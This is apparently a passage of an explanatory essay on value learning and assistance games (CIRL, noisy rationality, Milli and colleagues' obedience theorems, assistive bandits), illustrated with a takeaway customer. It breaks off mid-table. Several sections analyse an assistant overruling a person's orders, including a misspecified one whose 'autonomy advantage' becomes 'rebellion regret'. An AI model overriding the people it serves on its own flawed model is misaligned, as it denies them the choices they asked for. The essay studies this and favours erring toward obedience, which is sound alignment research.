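# Whether an AI assistant can be more rational than the person it serves

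## What the assistant has to learn, and the objection

Value learning is the study of AI systems that work out what a person wants instead of receiving a fixed goal from a programmer. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes a formal model of this problem, known as CIRL. It is a game in which a person and an AI assistant are both scored by the person's own standard, which only the person knows at the start. The assistant has to learn that standard during the game, largely from what the person does.

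People's goals are difficult to learn. Suppose somebody orders a heavy fried chicken takeaway on most weeknights, regrets it by bedtime, and says over breakfast that they want to eat better. An assistant with access to both their order history and what they say has conflicting evidence about what they want. Critics of CIRL ask how a machine can identify a person's goals by learning from them if the person cannot identify those goals themselves. The person's confusion also affects the evidence, and the machine has little else to go on.

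Defenders of the approach accept the premise. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the CIRL paper, described humans as "irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed, computationally limited" in a conference slide (2017). Filan (2020), introducing a podcast interview with the researcher Rohin Shah, explained that this is a problem for designers because the simplest way to infer people's goals is to assume they pursue them optimally. Programmers could instead build in a description of exactly how people fall short, but nobody knows enough to write one.

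### Learning a reward function from behaviour

A reward function assigns each outcome or action a number for how much the person values it. For the takeaway customer, it might assign 3 to an evening with a light meal and 1 to an evening with heartburn. Programmers usually write these functions by hand and often get them wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook example of a vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt. It gets the most reward by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again, indefinitely. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), Russell thinks nobody can include and correctly weight every goal, exception and caveat, or even know what the right ones are.

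Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) avoids the writing. Ordinary planning starts from a reward function and produces behaviour. IRL starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, so that an assistant which observes someone walking to the coffee machine every morning infers that they value coffee. Call the unknown numbers in the reward function θ. In its Bayesian form, which Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, uses as background, IRL weighs each candidate θ by how well it predicts what the person did:

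P(θ | behaviour) ∝ P(θ) × ∏ P(action | situation, θ)

The last factor contains the model of the person, which gives the probability that someone with this θ would take the observed action. If the model assumes that people always take the best action for their θ, the assistant has to conclude from a single late order of fried chicken that the customer likes heartburn. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) makes the same point with chess. Somebody who loses a game has mistakenly made a move that led to a forced loss, but a machine that assumed perfect rationality might well conclude that the player preferred to lose.

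The usual repair is noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality. The person chooses an option with probability proportional to exp(value/β), where β measures how random the choice is. Take the customer's values of 3 and 1. At β = 1 they choose the light meal about 88% of the time, and at β = 4 about 62%. As β approaches zero they stop making mistakes, and as it grows they might as well toss a coin. (Some sources count the other way: lecture slides from the University of Utah use an "inverse temperature", which is 1/β, so that a high number there means fewer errors.)

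Under this model an occasional lapse no longer misleads the assistant much. But the formula cannot produce a customer who chooses the worse of two options more often, because it always makes the better one likelier, however large β gets. So if the customer orders the heavy meal on eight nights out of ten for long enough to outweigh the prior, an assistant that relies on the orders and on this formula must conclude that the customer values the heavy meal more, by β × ln 4, or roughly 1.4β. Random slips average out over many evenings. Giving in to temptation is a systematic error because it favors the heavy meal every time, so more evenings of data only make the assistant surer of the wrong answer.

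### The CIRL game

Plain IRL also leaves open what an assistant should do with the reward function it learns. A robot that adopted the person's reward as its own would try to drink the coffee. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the lead author of the CIRL paper, said in a later interview with Filan that the assistant should instead observe the morning routine and, the next day, make the coffee while the person is washing their face. He considers this a minor fix. The bigger change is that the person knows the assistant is watching and can act differently to teach it.

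A CIRL game is a tuple M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩. The superscripts H and R stand for "human" and "robot", the paper's names for the person and the assistant.

- S is the set of states the world can be in.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the person and to the assistant.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) is the probability of the next state, given the current state and both actions.
- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters, and R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the single reward function by which both players score.
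- P₀(s, θ) is the prior, a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know.
- γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards.

The game starts with s and θ drawn from the prior. Only the person observes θ. At each step both see the state, act and get the same reward, and each sees what the other did. The assistant's policy (its rule for choosing actions) can depend only on the history of states and actions, so anything the assistant learns about θ beyond the prior comes from the person's behaviour. In the takeaway case, the person can order, cook or type a message, and the assistant can make suggestions or buy vegetables. Here θ is the weight on the pleasure of tonight's dinner relative to how the person feels tomorrow.

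CIRL is the simplest kind of assistance game. In an assistance game, the person and the assistant share the person's reward function, but the assistant does not know what it is. Other assistance games drop one or another of CIRL's assumptions.

The person doesn't have to be able to put θ into words, because "observes θ" means only that their behaviour can depend on it. Someone who picks the right soup every time satisfies this condition even if they cannot say what makes a soup right. Words are one kind of evidence among others, and Russell's list in *If We Succeed* includes choices, inaction, commands, requests, permissions and even artifacts.

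Filan asked Hadfield-Menell whether a person could simply type out the entire reward function. He answered that this is a legitimate solution of the game but an incredibly brittle one. The person encodes their preferences in symbols and the assistant decodes them. If the two use even slightly different codes, there is no limit to how bad the result can be, and some small mismatches would have the assistant minimising what the person wants. A full specification would also have to cover every situation the system might meet, and nobody can think of them all. Learning from ordinary behaviour gives the assistant less information but tolerates more error. It relies on people being able to do roughly what they want, which Hadfield-Menell calls "not a crazy assumption about people". He is surely right about most of what most people do, but the takeaway customer is a problem because the assumption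 fails night after night on this one matter.

### What Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in 2016

Their first theorem concerns computation. In general, the computation needed to plan for two cooperating players with private information can grow doubly exponentially. In CIRL the only private information is θ, so the problem can be recast as one for a coordinator who sees only what both players can see. Each turn, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the person a rule of the form "if your θ is this, do that". This is a single-agent planning problem under uncertainty, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), with only |S| × |Θ| hidden states. For any pair of policies in the game, some coordinator policy achieves the same total reward. The best joint plan therefore depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief about θ, not on the full history.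 The single-agent problem can still be very hard to solve, as they acknowledge, but it is exponentially easier than the general one.

A further theorem, about teaching, shows that in some games a person does worse by acting as if the assistant were not there. The proof uses the example of a small office-supplies business. The person can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The assistant watches, then makes 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely beforehand.

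If θ is 0.49, the person slightly prefers staples. Acting as if alone, they make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each would be worth only 1. An assistant that expects this behaviour learns only that θ is below 0.5. By another theorem in the paper, its best policy is to act on the average of the values of θ it still considers possible, here 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person had made one of each, the assistant would have made 50 of each, worth 50. The person would have given up 0.02 at the start to gain 4.1 later. In the best joint plan, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, about 0.45 to 0.55. At the lower limit, 92 staples in all, worth 92(1 − θ), are worth 51, the same as the mixed choices.

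The paper's experiments test this idea on a grid where some squares are worth more than others. An "expert" demonstration goes straight to the best square and stays there, so the assistant learns where the maximum is and little else. A teaching demonstration also visits the other good region. Across 500 random settings of θ per condition, the assistant's estimate was closer to the true reward function after teaching demonstrations, and it lost less reward by acting on that estimate. A follow-up varied β, which sets how error-prone the assistant expects its teacher to be. The assistant did best in the middle of the range, so some allowance for error helps even when the teacher is skilful. If β is very large, the assistant treats behaviour as noise and learns nothing, while near zero too many values of θ lead to the same predicted path.

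These results bear less on the objection than one might hope. The "people" in the experiments were algorithms that knew θ exactly. The theorems describe the best that two players could do if they agreed on a plan in advance, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it "clearly infeasible in reality" to program both players that way. The person who makes one staple and one paperclip departs from the obvious choice as a clever way to teach the assistant, but the takeaway customer isn't teaching anyone. The definition of the game is unaffected by these limits, because it specifies what the person knows but not how well they act on it. A defender can therefore keep the game and put a fallible person in it, which is where the replies to the objection begin.

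### Means and ends

Russell traces the usual notion of rationality to Aristotle, who wrote that we deliberate "not about ends, but about means". On this notion, an action is rational if it can be expected to achieve the agent's objectives, whatever those are. An assistant that is more rational than the person it serves is therefore better at choosing actions that achieve that person's goals. It need not have better goals, and on Russell's account it should have none of its own. The first of three design principles in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* is that the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences.

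Hadfield-Menell makes a related distinction between information about what will happen if one takes a given action and information about how to value the results. An assistant can easily know more than the customer about what will happen. It may have a record of how the customer slept after each of the last fifty dinners, while the customer remembers perhaps three. But it depends on the customer for information about value. A machine can know less than a person about what matters to them and still pick their dinner better, much as an accountant can save a client money without any view on how the client should spend it. In its plain form, the objection proves too much, because it would also imply that the accountant can't do this.

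The line is harder to draw in the takeaway case than in the accountant's office, because the pleasure of fried chicken at nine o'clock could be one of the customer's ends or an obstacle to them. *Learning meta preferences*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, raises this problem for CIRL, which assumes that the person knows the true reward function and wants to maximise it. The post argues that, because this assumption is false, an assistant could legitimately conclude either that the person's choices show their true preferences or that their statements do, and nothing in the design favours either conclusion. Calling the order a mistake requires a normative assumption about which behaviour counts as error. An impossibility theorem, covered in a later section, shows that behaviour alone cannot supply that assumption.

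### Four ways of failing to identify a goal

"The person cannot identify their goals" can describe at least four different situations, and an answer to one is often no answer to another.

A person can know exactly what they want and still choose badly. The customer wants to sleep, knows that fried food keeps them awake, and orders it anyway because they are tired and the app is open. CIRL's assumption about θ holds here, but the assumption that choices follow θ apart from random noise fails. The next section presents the case that an assistant can correct such mistakes, and a later section discusses how accurate the assistant's model of human error has to be.

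Being unable to articulate a goal is a separate, milder problem for CIRL. Many people can recognise a good dinner but cannot describe one in advance. Russell gives this inability as a reason for building machines that respond to human values "whatever they are", and the definition of the game already allows for it, since a person's conduct can reveal θ. The problem recurs for methods that work through language, so it belongs in the section on feedback training and written principles.

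A person may also not yet know what they like. Hadfield-Menell's example is somebody from a society without tea or coffee. If they choose tea on their first morning, they are guessing, and an assistant that always serves them tea afterwards has learned from that guess. CIRL assumes that the person has observed θ, which is false in this case. A later model relaxes this assumption, as described in the section on people who are still finding out what they want.

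Finally, there may be no settled preference to find. The customer wants the chicken at nine and wants not to have ordered it at eleven, and their answer to "what do you really want?" may depend on who asks and how. *Learning meta preferences* gives starker cases, such as addicts who want to stay addicted but would never have wanted to be if they had not started. Russell asks whether a machine should help the person of 2022 or the same person in 2035. Hadfield-Menell himself is uneasy about θ here. He told Filan that if θ stands for what someone would want overall, it may no longer be reasonable to say that they observe it at the start, and if it stands for how they feel from day to day, it does not stay fixed as the model requires. A better model of human error will not help an assistant if there is no θ against which to define an error. The section on preferences that do not exist until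 a choice is posed discusses this problem, and the next section examines proposals to ask what the person would want on reflection.

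## The case that an assistant can correct the mistakes of a person who knows the goal

Suppose the takeaway customer prefers the light meal and knows it. Every evening they choose between the same two dishes, and the light one is worth 1 more to them than the heavy one. They are often tired, so they pick the light meal only 70% of the time. Under noisy rationality this corresponds to a β of about 1.18, because exp(1/1.18) is roughly 7/3, the ratio of light meals to heavy ones.

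An obedient assistant, which orders whatever the customer asks for, gets the right dinner 70% of the time and never improves. A second assistant counts each evening's order together with all the earlier ones and brings the dish ordered most often. It is right 83.7% of the time after 5 orders and 95.0% after 15. It does this without any knowledge of nutrition or any preference about dinner. Its only advantage is that it can pool the orders from fifteen evenings, while the customer decides on a single evening, when tired.

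Using the tally also follows from the Bayesian formula for IRL here. If the assistant starts out thinking that either dish is equally likely to be the better one, and knows that the customer picks correctly 70% of the time, each light order multiplies the odds in favour of the light meal by 7/3 and each heavy order divides them by 7/3. If the customer has ordered light ten times and heavy four times, and asks for heavy tonight, the tally is ten to five and the odds that they prefer the light meal are (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. An assistant that overrules them tonight has a 98.6% chance of being right.

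So the critics' premise can be true and their conclusion still false. The assistant learns only from the customer, who gets it wrong three nights in ten. But those nights are a minority, and the assistant can tell that without knowing in advance which nights they were.

### Evidence from people's own judgements

Psychologists measured this effect long before anyone proposed it for AI assistants. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only the patients' scores on a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, he fitted a linear formula that predicted the psychologist's ratings from 11 questionnaire scores. Although he did not use the patients' actual diagnoses to fit the formulas, 86% of the formulas agreed with the diagnoses better than the psychologists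 they imitated. When he fitted the formulas to a tenth of the cases and compared them with the psychologists on the rest, the formulas were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

The average improvement was small. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula reached 0.31. Goldberg's algebra shows where the gain comes from and what limits it:

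gain = G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) − C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₛ measures how well a linear formula reproduces the psychologist's ratings, and Rₑ measures how well the best linear formula predicts the diagnoses. G is the agreement between those two formulas. C measures how much the psychologist picks up of what the linear formulas miss in the diagnoses. Replacing the psychologist with the formula removes inconsistency, which is the first term, but also loses some real knowledge, which is the second. With Goldberg's averages for the typical psychologist, the first term is about 0.07 and the second about 0.05. An assistant that overrules a person also removes inconsistency and loses knowledge, and the gain is not guaranteed to exceed the loss.

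On the available evidence, a model of a judge is usually more accurate than the judge. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, pooled 35 studies comparing the two, covering 52 tasks from medicine to weather forecasting. The model was more accurate in 42 of the tasks, and the average gain in correlation was 0.07. The gain was 0.12 over novices and 0.03 over experts. A larger gain over novices would be expected if they are less consistent, but Kaufmann and Wittmann did not consider the evidence for a difference clear.

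A study of chess found a larger effect. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the next move in human games, without giving them the players' ratings or the rules. A model that samples its moves in proportion to their predicted probability reproduces the players' blunders, but one that almost always plays the most probable move is in effect taking a majority vote among the players. Models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, or up to 1300, reached a rating of around 1500 when they played the second way. Zhang and colleagues also prove that always choosing a single person's most probable answer beats that person, if they give the best answer except when they answer at random.

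The third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not play better than they did. The suggested explanation is that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, while a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. Presumably the 2000-rated player mostly has a better understanding of the game, which a model can't get by taking a majority vote among weaker players.

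### When the mistakes lean one way

If temptation is stronger in the takeaway example, so that the customer still values the light meal more but orders it only 40% of the time, the obedient assistant is right 40% of the time. The tallying assistant is right 31.7% of the time after 5 orders, 21.3% after 15, and only about 2% after 101. In a typical run of 15 evenings, the customer orders the heavy meal nine times and the light meal six times. An assistant that still assumes the customer orders the preferred meal 70% of the time would be confident in the wrong answer, putting the odds at almost 13 to 1 that the customer prefers the heavy meal.

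| Person picks the better dish | Obedient assistant is right | Tally of 5 orders is right | Tally of 15 orders is right | With unlimited orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 99.1% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 70% | 70% | 83.7% | 95.0% | 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 68.3% | 78.7% | 100% |
| 40% | 40% | 31.7% | 21.3% | 0% |

The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the same arithmetic for juries in 1785. If jurors vote independently, a bigger jury gives better verdicts when each juror is more likely to be right than wrong. When each is more likely to be wrong, the best jury has one member, which for the assistant corresponds to obeying tonight's order.

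When there are more than two options, a person can be wrong most of the time and still be a good teacher. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on paragraphs by 100 simulated experts, each of whom had only 20% of a set of invented facts right. The model answered over 80% of questions correctly, because the experts' errors were independent and scattered over many wrong answers, while their correct answers agreed. Abreu and colleagues add that real non-experts often share misconceptions, which makes a majority vote unreliable. The vote fails when one particular mistake is more common than the right choice. Fried chicken is such a mistake for this customer, but noisy rationality assumes that no mistake is more common than the right choice.

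An assistant that knew about the customer's weakness could infer that the customer prefers the meal ordered less often, and it would be right 78.7% of the time after 15 orders. But it could not learn of the weakness from the orders alone, because nine heavy orders out of fifteen are just as likely from a customer who prefers the heavy meal and picks it 60% of the time.

### Milli and colleagues' model of supervision

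Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) turned the comparison between the two assistants into a general theory in *Should Robots be Obedient?*. Their model, a supervision POMDP, keeps CIRL's shared reward function and a θ that only the person knows. At each step, the person orders the assistant to take an action. The assistant sees the order and the current situation, then either obeys or does something else.

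The reward for an action a in situation s is θᵀφ(s, a), where φ(s, a) lists the action's features, such as a dish's price, saltiness and heaviness, and θ gives the weight the person puts on each. The person may be rational, always ordering the best action, or noisily rational, with β defined as it is here. For most of the paper, Milli and colleagues assume that the situation at one step doesn't affect the situation at the next. The assistant then has no reason to plan ahead or experiment, and only decides at each step whether to follow the order.

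The takeaway example is the special case in which the menu never changes. In the general model, the menu can change with every order, so counting how often the person chose each dish isn't enough. The assistant has to work out from past orders how much the person cares about salt or price, and use that to judge dishes nobody has ordered before.

Two quantities describe how such an assistant behaves. Its obedience at step n is the probability that it does what the n-th order asks. Its autonomy advantage is the expected extra reward over simply following that order:

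Δₙ = E[R(sₙ, assistant's action) − R(sₙ, oₙ)]

where oₙ is the order. An obedient assistant has Δ = 0 at every step, so an assistant can only have a positive advantage if it sometimes disobeys. In the takeaway example, where the dishes differ by 1, the advantage after 15 orders is 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25 with the 70% customer and 0.213 − 0.40, or about −0.19, with the 40% customer.

### Why the best assistant does at least as well as an obedient one

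Theorem 1 concerns an assistant that acts on its posterior mean, the average of all candidate values of θ, weighted by how probable each is given the orders so far. It states that this assistant's expected advantage is never negative. The proof takes two steps. Because the reward is linear in θ, the expected reward of any action a after a history h of orders is

E[θᵀφ(a) | h] = E[θ | h]ᵀφ(a)

so the action with the highest expected reward is the one that is best for the posterior mean. And the ordered action is always among those the assistant could take. The best available action must therefore have an expected reward at least as high as the ordered one, after every history, and so Δₙ ≥ 0 at every step. It is zero throughout only if the assistant's policy amounts to obeying every order.

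The theorem guarantees a gain only on average, over people drawn from the assistant's own prior, and people with unusual wishes can still do worse. Suppose the assistant believes, correctly, that nine customers in ten prefer the light meal and that everyone orders their preferred dish 70% of the time. A new customer's first order is the heavy meal. The chance that they really prefer it is 0.1 × 0.7 / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3), or about 21%, so the assistant brings the light meal. It will bring the light meal on the first evening whatever anyone orders, and it will be right for 90% of customers, whereas obedience would have been right for 70%. But every customer who prefers the heavy meal gets the wrong dish that evening, and won't get the right one until their heavy orders outnumber their light ones by three.

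By Theorem 3, the best assistant always obeys if and only if the person is rational. If the person never errs, every θ that remains possible makes tonight's order the best action, so the average of those θ does too. The converse relies on learning. As long as the prior gives some weight to the true θ, the posterior mean converges to it, and the assistant ends up picking the best action every time. If the person still sometimes orders a worse action, the assistant must at some point disobey and do better as a result. Any amount of irrationality is enough, even one mistake in a thousand orders, although the assistant gains little from disobeying a person who errs so rarely.

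Theorem 2, the convergence result, applies to any method of estimating θ that eventually finds the true value. With such a method, the assistant's advantage approaches its maximum, which is the gap between the person's choices and perfect choices, and its rate of obedience approaches the probability that the person's order was the best available. For the customer whose order is best 70% of the time, the advantage approaches 0.3 and the assistant ends up following seven orders in ten.

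Less rational people therefore have more to gain in the long run, but an assistant takes longer to learn to correct them because each of their orders carries less information. In the table above, a customer who is right 60% of the time could eventually gain 40 percentage points, compared with 30 for a customer who is right 70% of the time. After 15 orders, however, the 60% customer has gained 18.7 points and the 70% customer 25.0. The 60% customer's gain overtakes the other's only at about the fortieth order.

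### The simulations

Milli and colleagues tested these predictions on simulated people. At the start of each episode, they drew the ten weights in θ from a standard normal distribution. At each step, they offered the person ten new actions, each with ten random features, and generated the person's order from the noisily rational formula with β = 2. When the values of two actions differ by a typical amount, about 4.5, a simulated person chooses the better one roughly 90% of the time.

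The assistant in these simulations used the maximum-likelihood estimate, the θ that would have made the orders so far most probable, with no prior. It did not use the posterior mean, which can take a great deal of computation in complex environments. The assistant's advantage was positive and rose towards the theoretical maximum as orders accumulated, while its obedience fell until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. When the experimenters made the person more irrational, the advantage rose more slowly but to a higher level, as predicted. Milli and colleagues have published a notebook that anyone can use to rerun every experiment.

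The maximum-likelihood assistant also follows the person's first order whenever some θ would make that order the best action, provided the designer allows large enough weights. No assistant that acts on an estimate of θ is more obedient at the first step. An assistant that uses the posterior mean may disobey such an order, as in the example of the customer with the minority taste.

Milli and colleagues call an order undominated if some θ makes it best, but some orders are not best for any θ. For example, if an assistant's only feature is portion size, the large portion is best when the weight on size is positive, and the small one is best when it is negative. This assistant will treat an order for a medium portion as a mistake and never bring one, even though the customer may want just enough to be full without leftovers.

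### What happens when the assistant's model is wrong

The theorems assume that the assistant's model of the person is correct. Milli and colleagues think it "almost certain" that real models of human preferences and behaviour will be incorrect, and they examine two ways a model can be wrong.

A wrong β does not harm the maximum-likelihood assistant's choices. In the noisily rational formula, θ and β appear only as the ratio θ/β, so an assistant that believes the person is twice as random as they really are will estimate weights that are twice as large. This doubles its estimate of every action's value but does not change the ranking, so it takes the same actions as it would with the right β.

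The posterior-mean assistant does not have this protection, because β determines how much weight it gives an order relative to the prior. In the example with the minority taste, an assistant that assumed customers were right 70% of the time overruled a first order of the heavy meal. If it had assumed 95%, it would have estimated a 68% chance that this customer preferred the heavy meal, and would have brought it. The assistant is therefore optimal only if it is given the right β, which Milli and colleagues count as a reason to prefer the cruder estimate.

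The protection covers only the amount of noise. No β is correct for the customer who picks the better dish 40% of the time, and the maximum-likelihood assistant makes the same wrong inference whichever β it uses. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people "are not truly noisily rational" and call for work on other models. Later researchers have responded by trying to learn people's biases from data.

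The assistant may also have the wrong list of features. Irrelevant features, such as the colour of the packaging, do little harm. In the simulations, an assistant with extra features still had a positive advantage and approached the maximum. It was also more obedient than it would have been with the correct list, probably because more features gave it more ways to explain an order as sensible.

An assistant that lacked a feature the person cares about was less obedient than it should have been, and its advantage could be negative, meaning the person would have been better off with an assistant that simply obeyed. As Milli and colleagues put it, "The autonomy advantage can easily become the rebellion regret." Suppose the customer avoids one restaurant because its food always arrives cold, and the assistant has no record of temperature. It will see the customer repeatedly pass over a good,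 cheap restaurant for no apparent reason, and start correcting the choice. This is the second term in Goldberg's equation, knowledge that the person has and the model lacks.

### A ten-order test for missing features

They propose a way for the assistant to notice the problem, based on the fact that the maximum-likelihood assistant follows any undominated first order. If its list of features is right and dominated orders are rare, its calculations should favor following nearly every first order it receives. If they often do not, something is probably missing from the list.

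The test works as follows.

1. For the first ten orders, the assistant obeys whatever the person says.
2. For each of the ten, it estimates θ from that order alone, as if it were the first it had ever received, and checks whether it would have followed the order.
3. If it would have followed nearly all of them, it switches to acting on its estimate of θ from the whole history. If not, it goes on obeying permanently.

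If four of the ten orders were for medium portions, an assistant that can represent only portion size would have followed just six, so it would fail the test and remain obedient. In the simulations, assistants that ran the test did better than the plain maximum-likelihood assistant when features were missing, and equally well when none were missing.

However, the test doesn't catch every faulty model. On a menu of two different dishes, each is best for some θ, so no order is dominated. The customer who gives in to temptation six nights in ten therefore passes on all ten orders, and the assistant then starts overruling them in favour of fried chicken. Larger cases can have the same problem, because when ten actions have nine or more randomly drawn features, each action is almost certainly best for some set of weights. In the paper's standard setting, an assistant missing only one of the ten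 relevant features would therefore pass. The test catches models that are far too simple but can miss slightly incomplete ones.

Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should aim in the long term for assistants that decide intelligently when to follow orders, and should meanwhile make sure that assistants err on the side of obedience. Their results suggest how: use the maximum-likelihood estimate, include too many features rather than too few, and begin with a period of plain obedience. This seems right, and it holds up even where their model of error does not. The obedient assistant serves the 40% customer badly, but it is right nearly twice as often as the one that tries to help. (The related off-switch game, which asks when an assistant should let a person shut it down, belongs with the later discussion of deference.)

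### What the theorems take for granted

All of these results assume that θ stays fixed, so an order from last spring counts for as much as tonight's. This equal weighting lets the assistant correct the person's mistakes, but it becomes a liability if their tastes change. Suppose the 70% customer has placed 14 light orders and 6 heavy ones when a new job or diet reverses their preference, and they start ordering heavy 70% of the time. Heavy orders will take about 20 more evenings to catch up with light ones, and on most of those evenings the assistant will overrule a correct order.

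The true θ also has to be among the values the assistant considers possible, and the person's errors have to be of the kind it expects. The second condition can be relaxed slightly for a noisily rational person when the assistant has the wrong β, but not for the customer with a systematic weakness for fried chicken.

Most importantly, the person has to know θ, as in CIRL. Recent work on assistance games keeps this assumption. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who interact over many rounds. It gives efficient algorithms with which the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint plan would have earned, and proves that achieving a larger fraction is computationally intractable. The person follows one of the two algorithms and observes the hidden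 information on which the reward depends. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the person also knows the objective, and the assistant initially does not. Neither model describes someone who is ordering from an unfamiliar menu and doesn't yet know which dish they will like.

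## The case that an assistant can help a person who is still finding out what they want

CIRL assumes that the person knows θ when the game starts. In the 2021 interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell conceded that this complete knowledge "seems perhaps fishy", especially if θ is never supposed to change. The assumption clearly fails in his example of a newcomer from a society without tea or coffee, whose first choice is a guess.

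Pooling choices, as the assistant in the previous section did, doesn't help when those choices are guesses, as likely to be wrong as right. But the newcomer can find out what they like by drinking, and an assistant can influence what they drink. Hadfield-Menell pointed out that the person and the assistant start with similar information but differ in how well they can compute, so the assistant may be able to help the person learn before it learns what they want.

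### The assistive bandit

A multi-armed bandit is a standard model of learning by trial and error, named after a row of slot machines. Each machine, or "arm", pays out at an unknown average rate. The player divides their turns between trying machines to learn about them and playing the one that has paid best so far. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) splits the player's job between a person and an assistant. Each round has three steps.

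1. The person suggests an option, based on what they have had so far and how much they liked it.
2. The assistant sees the suggestion and picks an option, which may be a different one.
3. The person gets the option the assistant picked and feels the reward. The assistant never sees the reward.

Here θ describes how rewarding each option tends to be, for example the chance that a cup of tea will be enjoyable. Neither player knows θ at the start. They want to keep their regret low, which is the total amount they lose by not having the best option every time:

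regret after T rounds = Σ (μ* − μₜ)

where μ* is the average reward of the best option and μₜ that of the option picked in round t. A pair is consistent if its regret per round shrinks to zero as the rounds go on.

Someone who already knows what they want is much easier to help. If their choices are independent and favour the best option, an assistant that picks whatever they have ordered most often keeps its expected regret below a fixed limit, however long the game lasts. For the customer in the previous section who ordered the better dish 70% of the time, that limit is at most about 12 dinners of the worse dish. There is no such limit when the person is still learning. In an ordinary bandit, regret grows at least in proportion to log T, and an assistant can't change this, because the suggestions contain no more information about θ than the rewards they are based on.

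### Helping someone who goes by what has worked

Proposition 2 covers a person whose most frequent suggestion is the option with the best average so far. They may suggest other options fairly often, and on their own they may give up on a good option after one bad experience. Chan and colleagues prove that some assistant can make the person and assistant consistent as a pair.

The proof constructs such an assistant. The assistant reserves infinitely many rounds for each option and picks that option in those rounds, whatever the person suggests. In every other round, it picks the option the person has suggested most often so far. Because the person keeps sampling every option, their average for each one converges to the true average, and the best option becomes the one they suggest most often. The reserved rounds become so rare over time that the average loss per round from them approaches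 zero.

This assistant makes the person try things they would have neglected, and it filters out their slips. But the proposition doesn't limit how long this takes. If the assistant set aside mornings 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on for coffee, a tea drinker would drink only nine compulsory cups of coffee in the first 1,000 mornings.

### What happens if the assistant treats a learner as an expert

Proposition 4 concerns an assistant without reserved rounds, which picks the person's most frequent suggestion. This is the right method for someone who knows what they want and occasionally makes a mistake, but it can fail permanently with a person who always suggests the option with the best average so far.

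Suppose the takeaway customer knows that an old favourite makes for a good evening half the time. They try a new dish that would make for a good evening 80% of the time, but the first one is bad. Its average is now zero, so the next evening they order the old favourite. They have now ordered each dish once, and if the assistant breaks ties in favour of the latest order, it brings the old favourite. The customer learns nothing more about the new dish and never suggests it again, so they lose an average of 0.3 good evenings per evening for as long as the arrangement lasts. Because the first try is bad for one in five such customers, the average loss across all of them is at least 0.06 good evenings per evening, and it never shrinks.

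The assistant's confidence is more worrying. After 30 evenings it has counted 29 orders for the old favourite and one for the new dish. If it assumes that each order is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, it puts the odds that the customer prefers the old favourite at about 20 billion to one. But the orders aren't independent, because all 29 result from a single bad dinner. A greedy customer would have kept ordering the old favourite even without an assistant, but an assistant that expects the customer to be still learning what they like has a reason to bring the new dish again.

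The same thing can happen in recommender systems, according to *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022). In the paper's model, the system offers two items and the user picks one. Users can judge an item reliably only if they have tried similar ones. A slight bias in early recommendations therefore skews what users learn, which skews their choices and then the next recommendations. A user might reject the best item in the catalogue, gain no experience of anything like it, and reject it again every time it comes up.

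Yao and colleagues' algorithm keeps a set of tastes the user might have and narrows it after a comparison only when it can rely on the user's answer. Over T recommendations, its total regret grows roughly as T^(½+γ), where γ runs from 0 for a user who learns fast towards ½ for one whose estimates barely converge. Ignoring constants, over 10,000 recommendations the regret per recommendation falls by a factor of 100 if γ is 0 and by a factor of 10 if γ is ¼. It doesn't fall at all if γ is ½, and Yao and colleagues argue that no system could do better with a user whose estimates stay a fixed distance from the truth. The algorithm's help therefore depends on the user's own estimates improving.

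Even very coarse feedback can be enough to help a person who is still finding out what they want. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (2021) describes a system that learns only from whether users accept or reject its recommendations. The upper bound on the number of recommendations it needs to find the best item with probability 1 − δ is proportional to 1/δ, so raising that probability from 95% to 99% multiplies the bound by five.

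### A poor learner who is easy to help

Proposition 5 shows that better learners don't always do better with an assistant. Its example uses a simple rule called win-stay-lose-shift, which suggests the same drink again if the last one was good and another if it was bad. Suppose that 80% of coffees and 40% of teas are good. Someone who follows this rule without an assistant switches away from coffee after one cup in five and from tea after three cups in five, so in the long run they still drink tea on a quarter of mornings.

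With an assistant that knows the rule, the same person can do as well as the best possible learner. The table shows how this works over five mornings.

| Morning | Person suggests | What the assistant infers | Assistant makes | How it was (only the person knows) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tea | Nothing yet | Tea | Bad |
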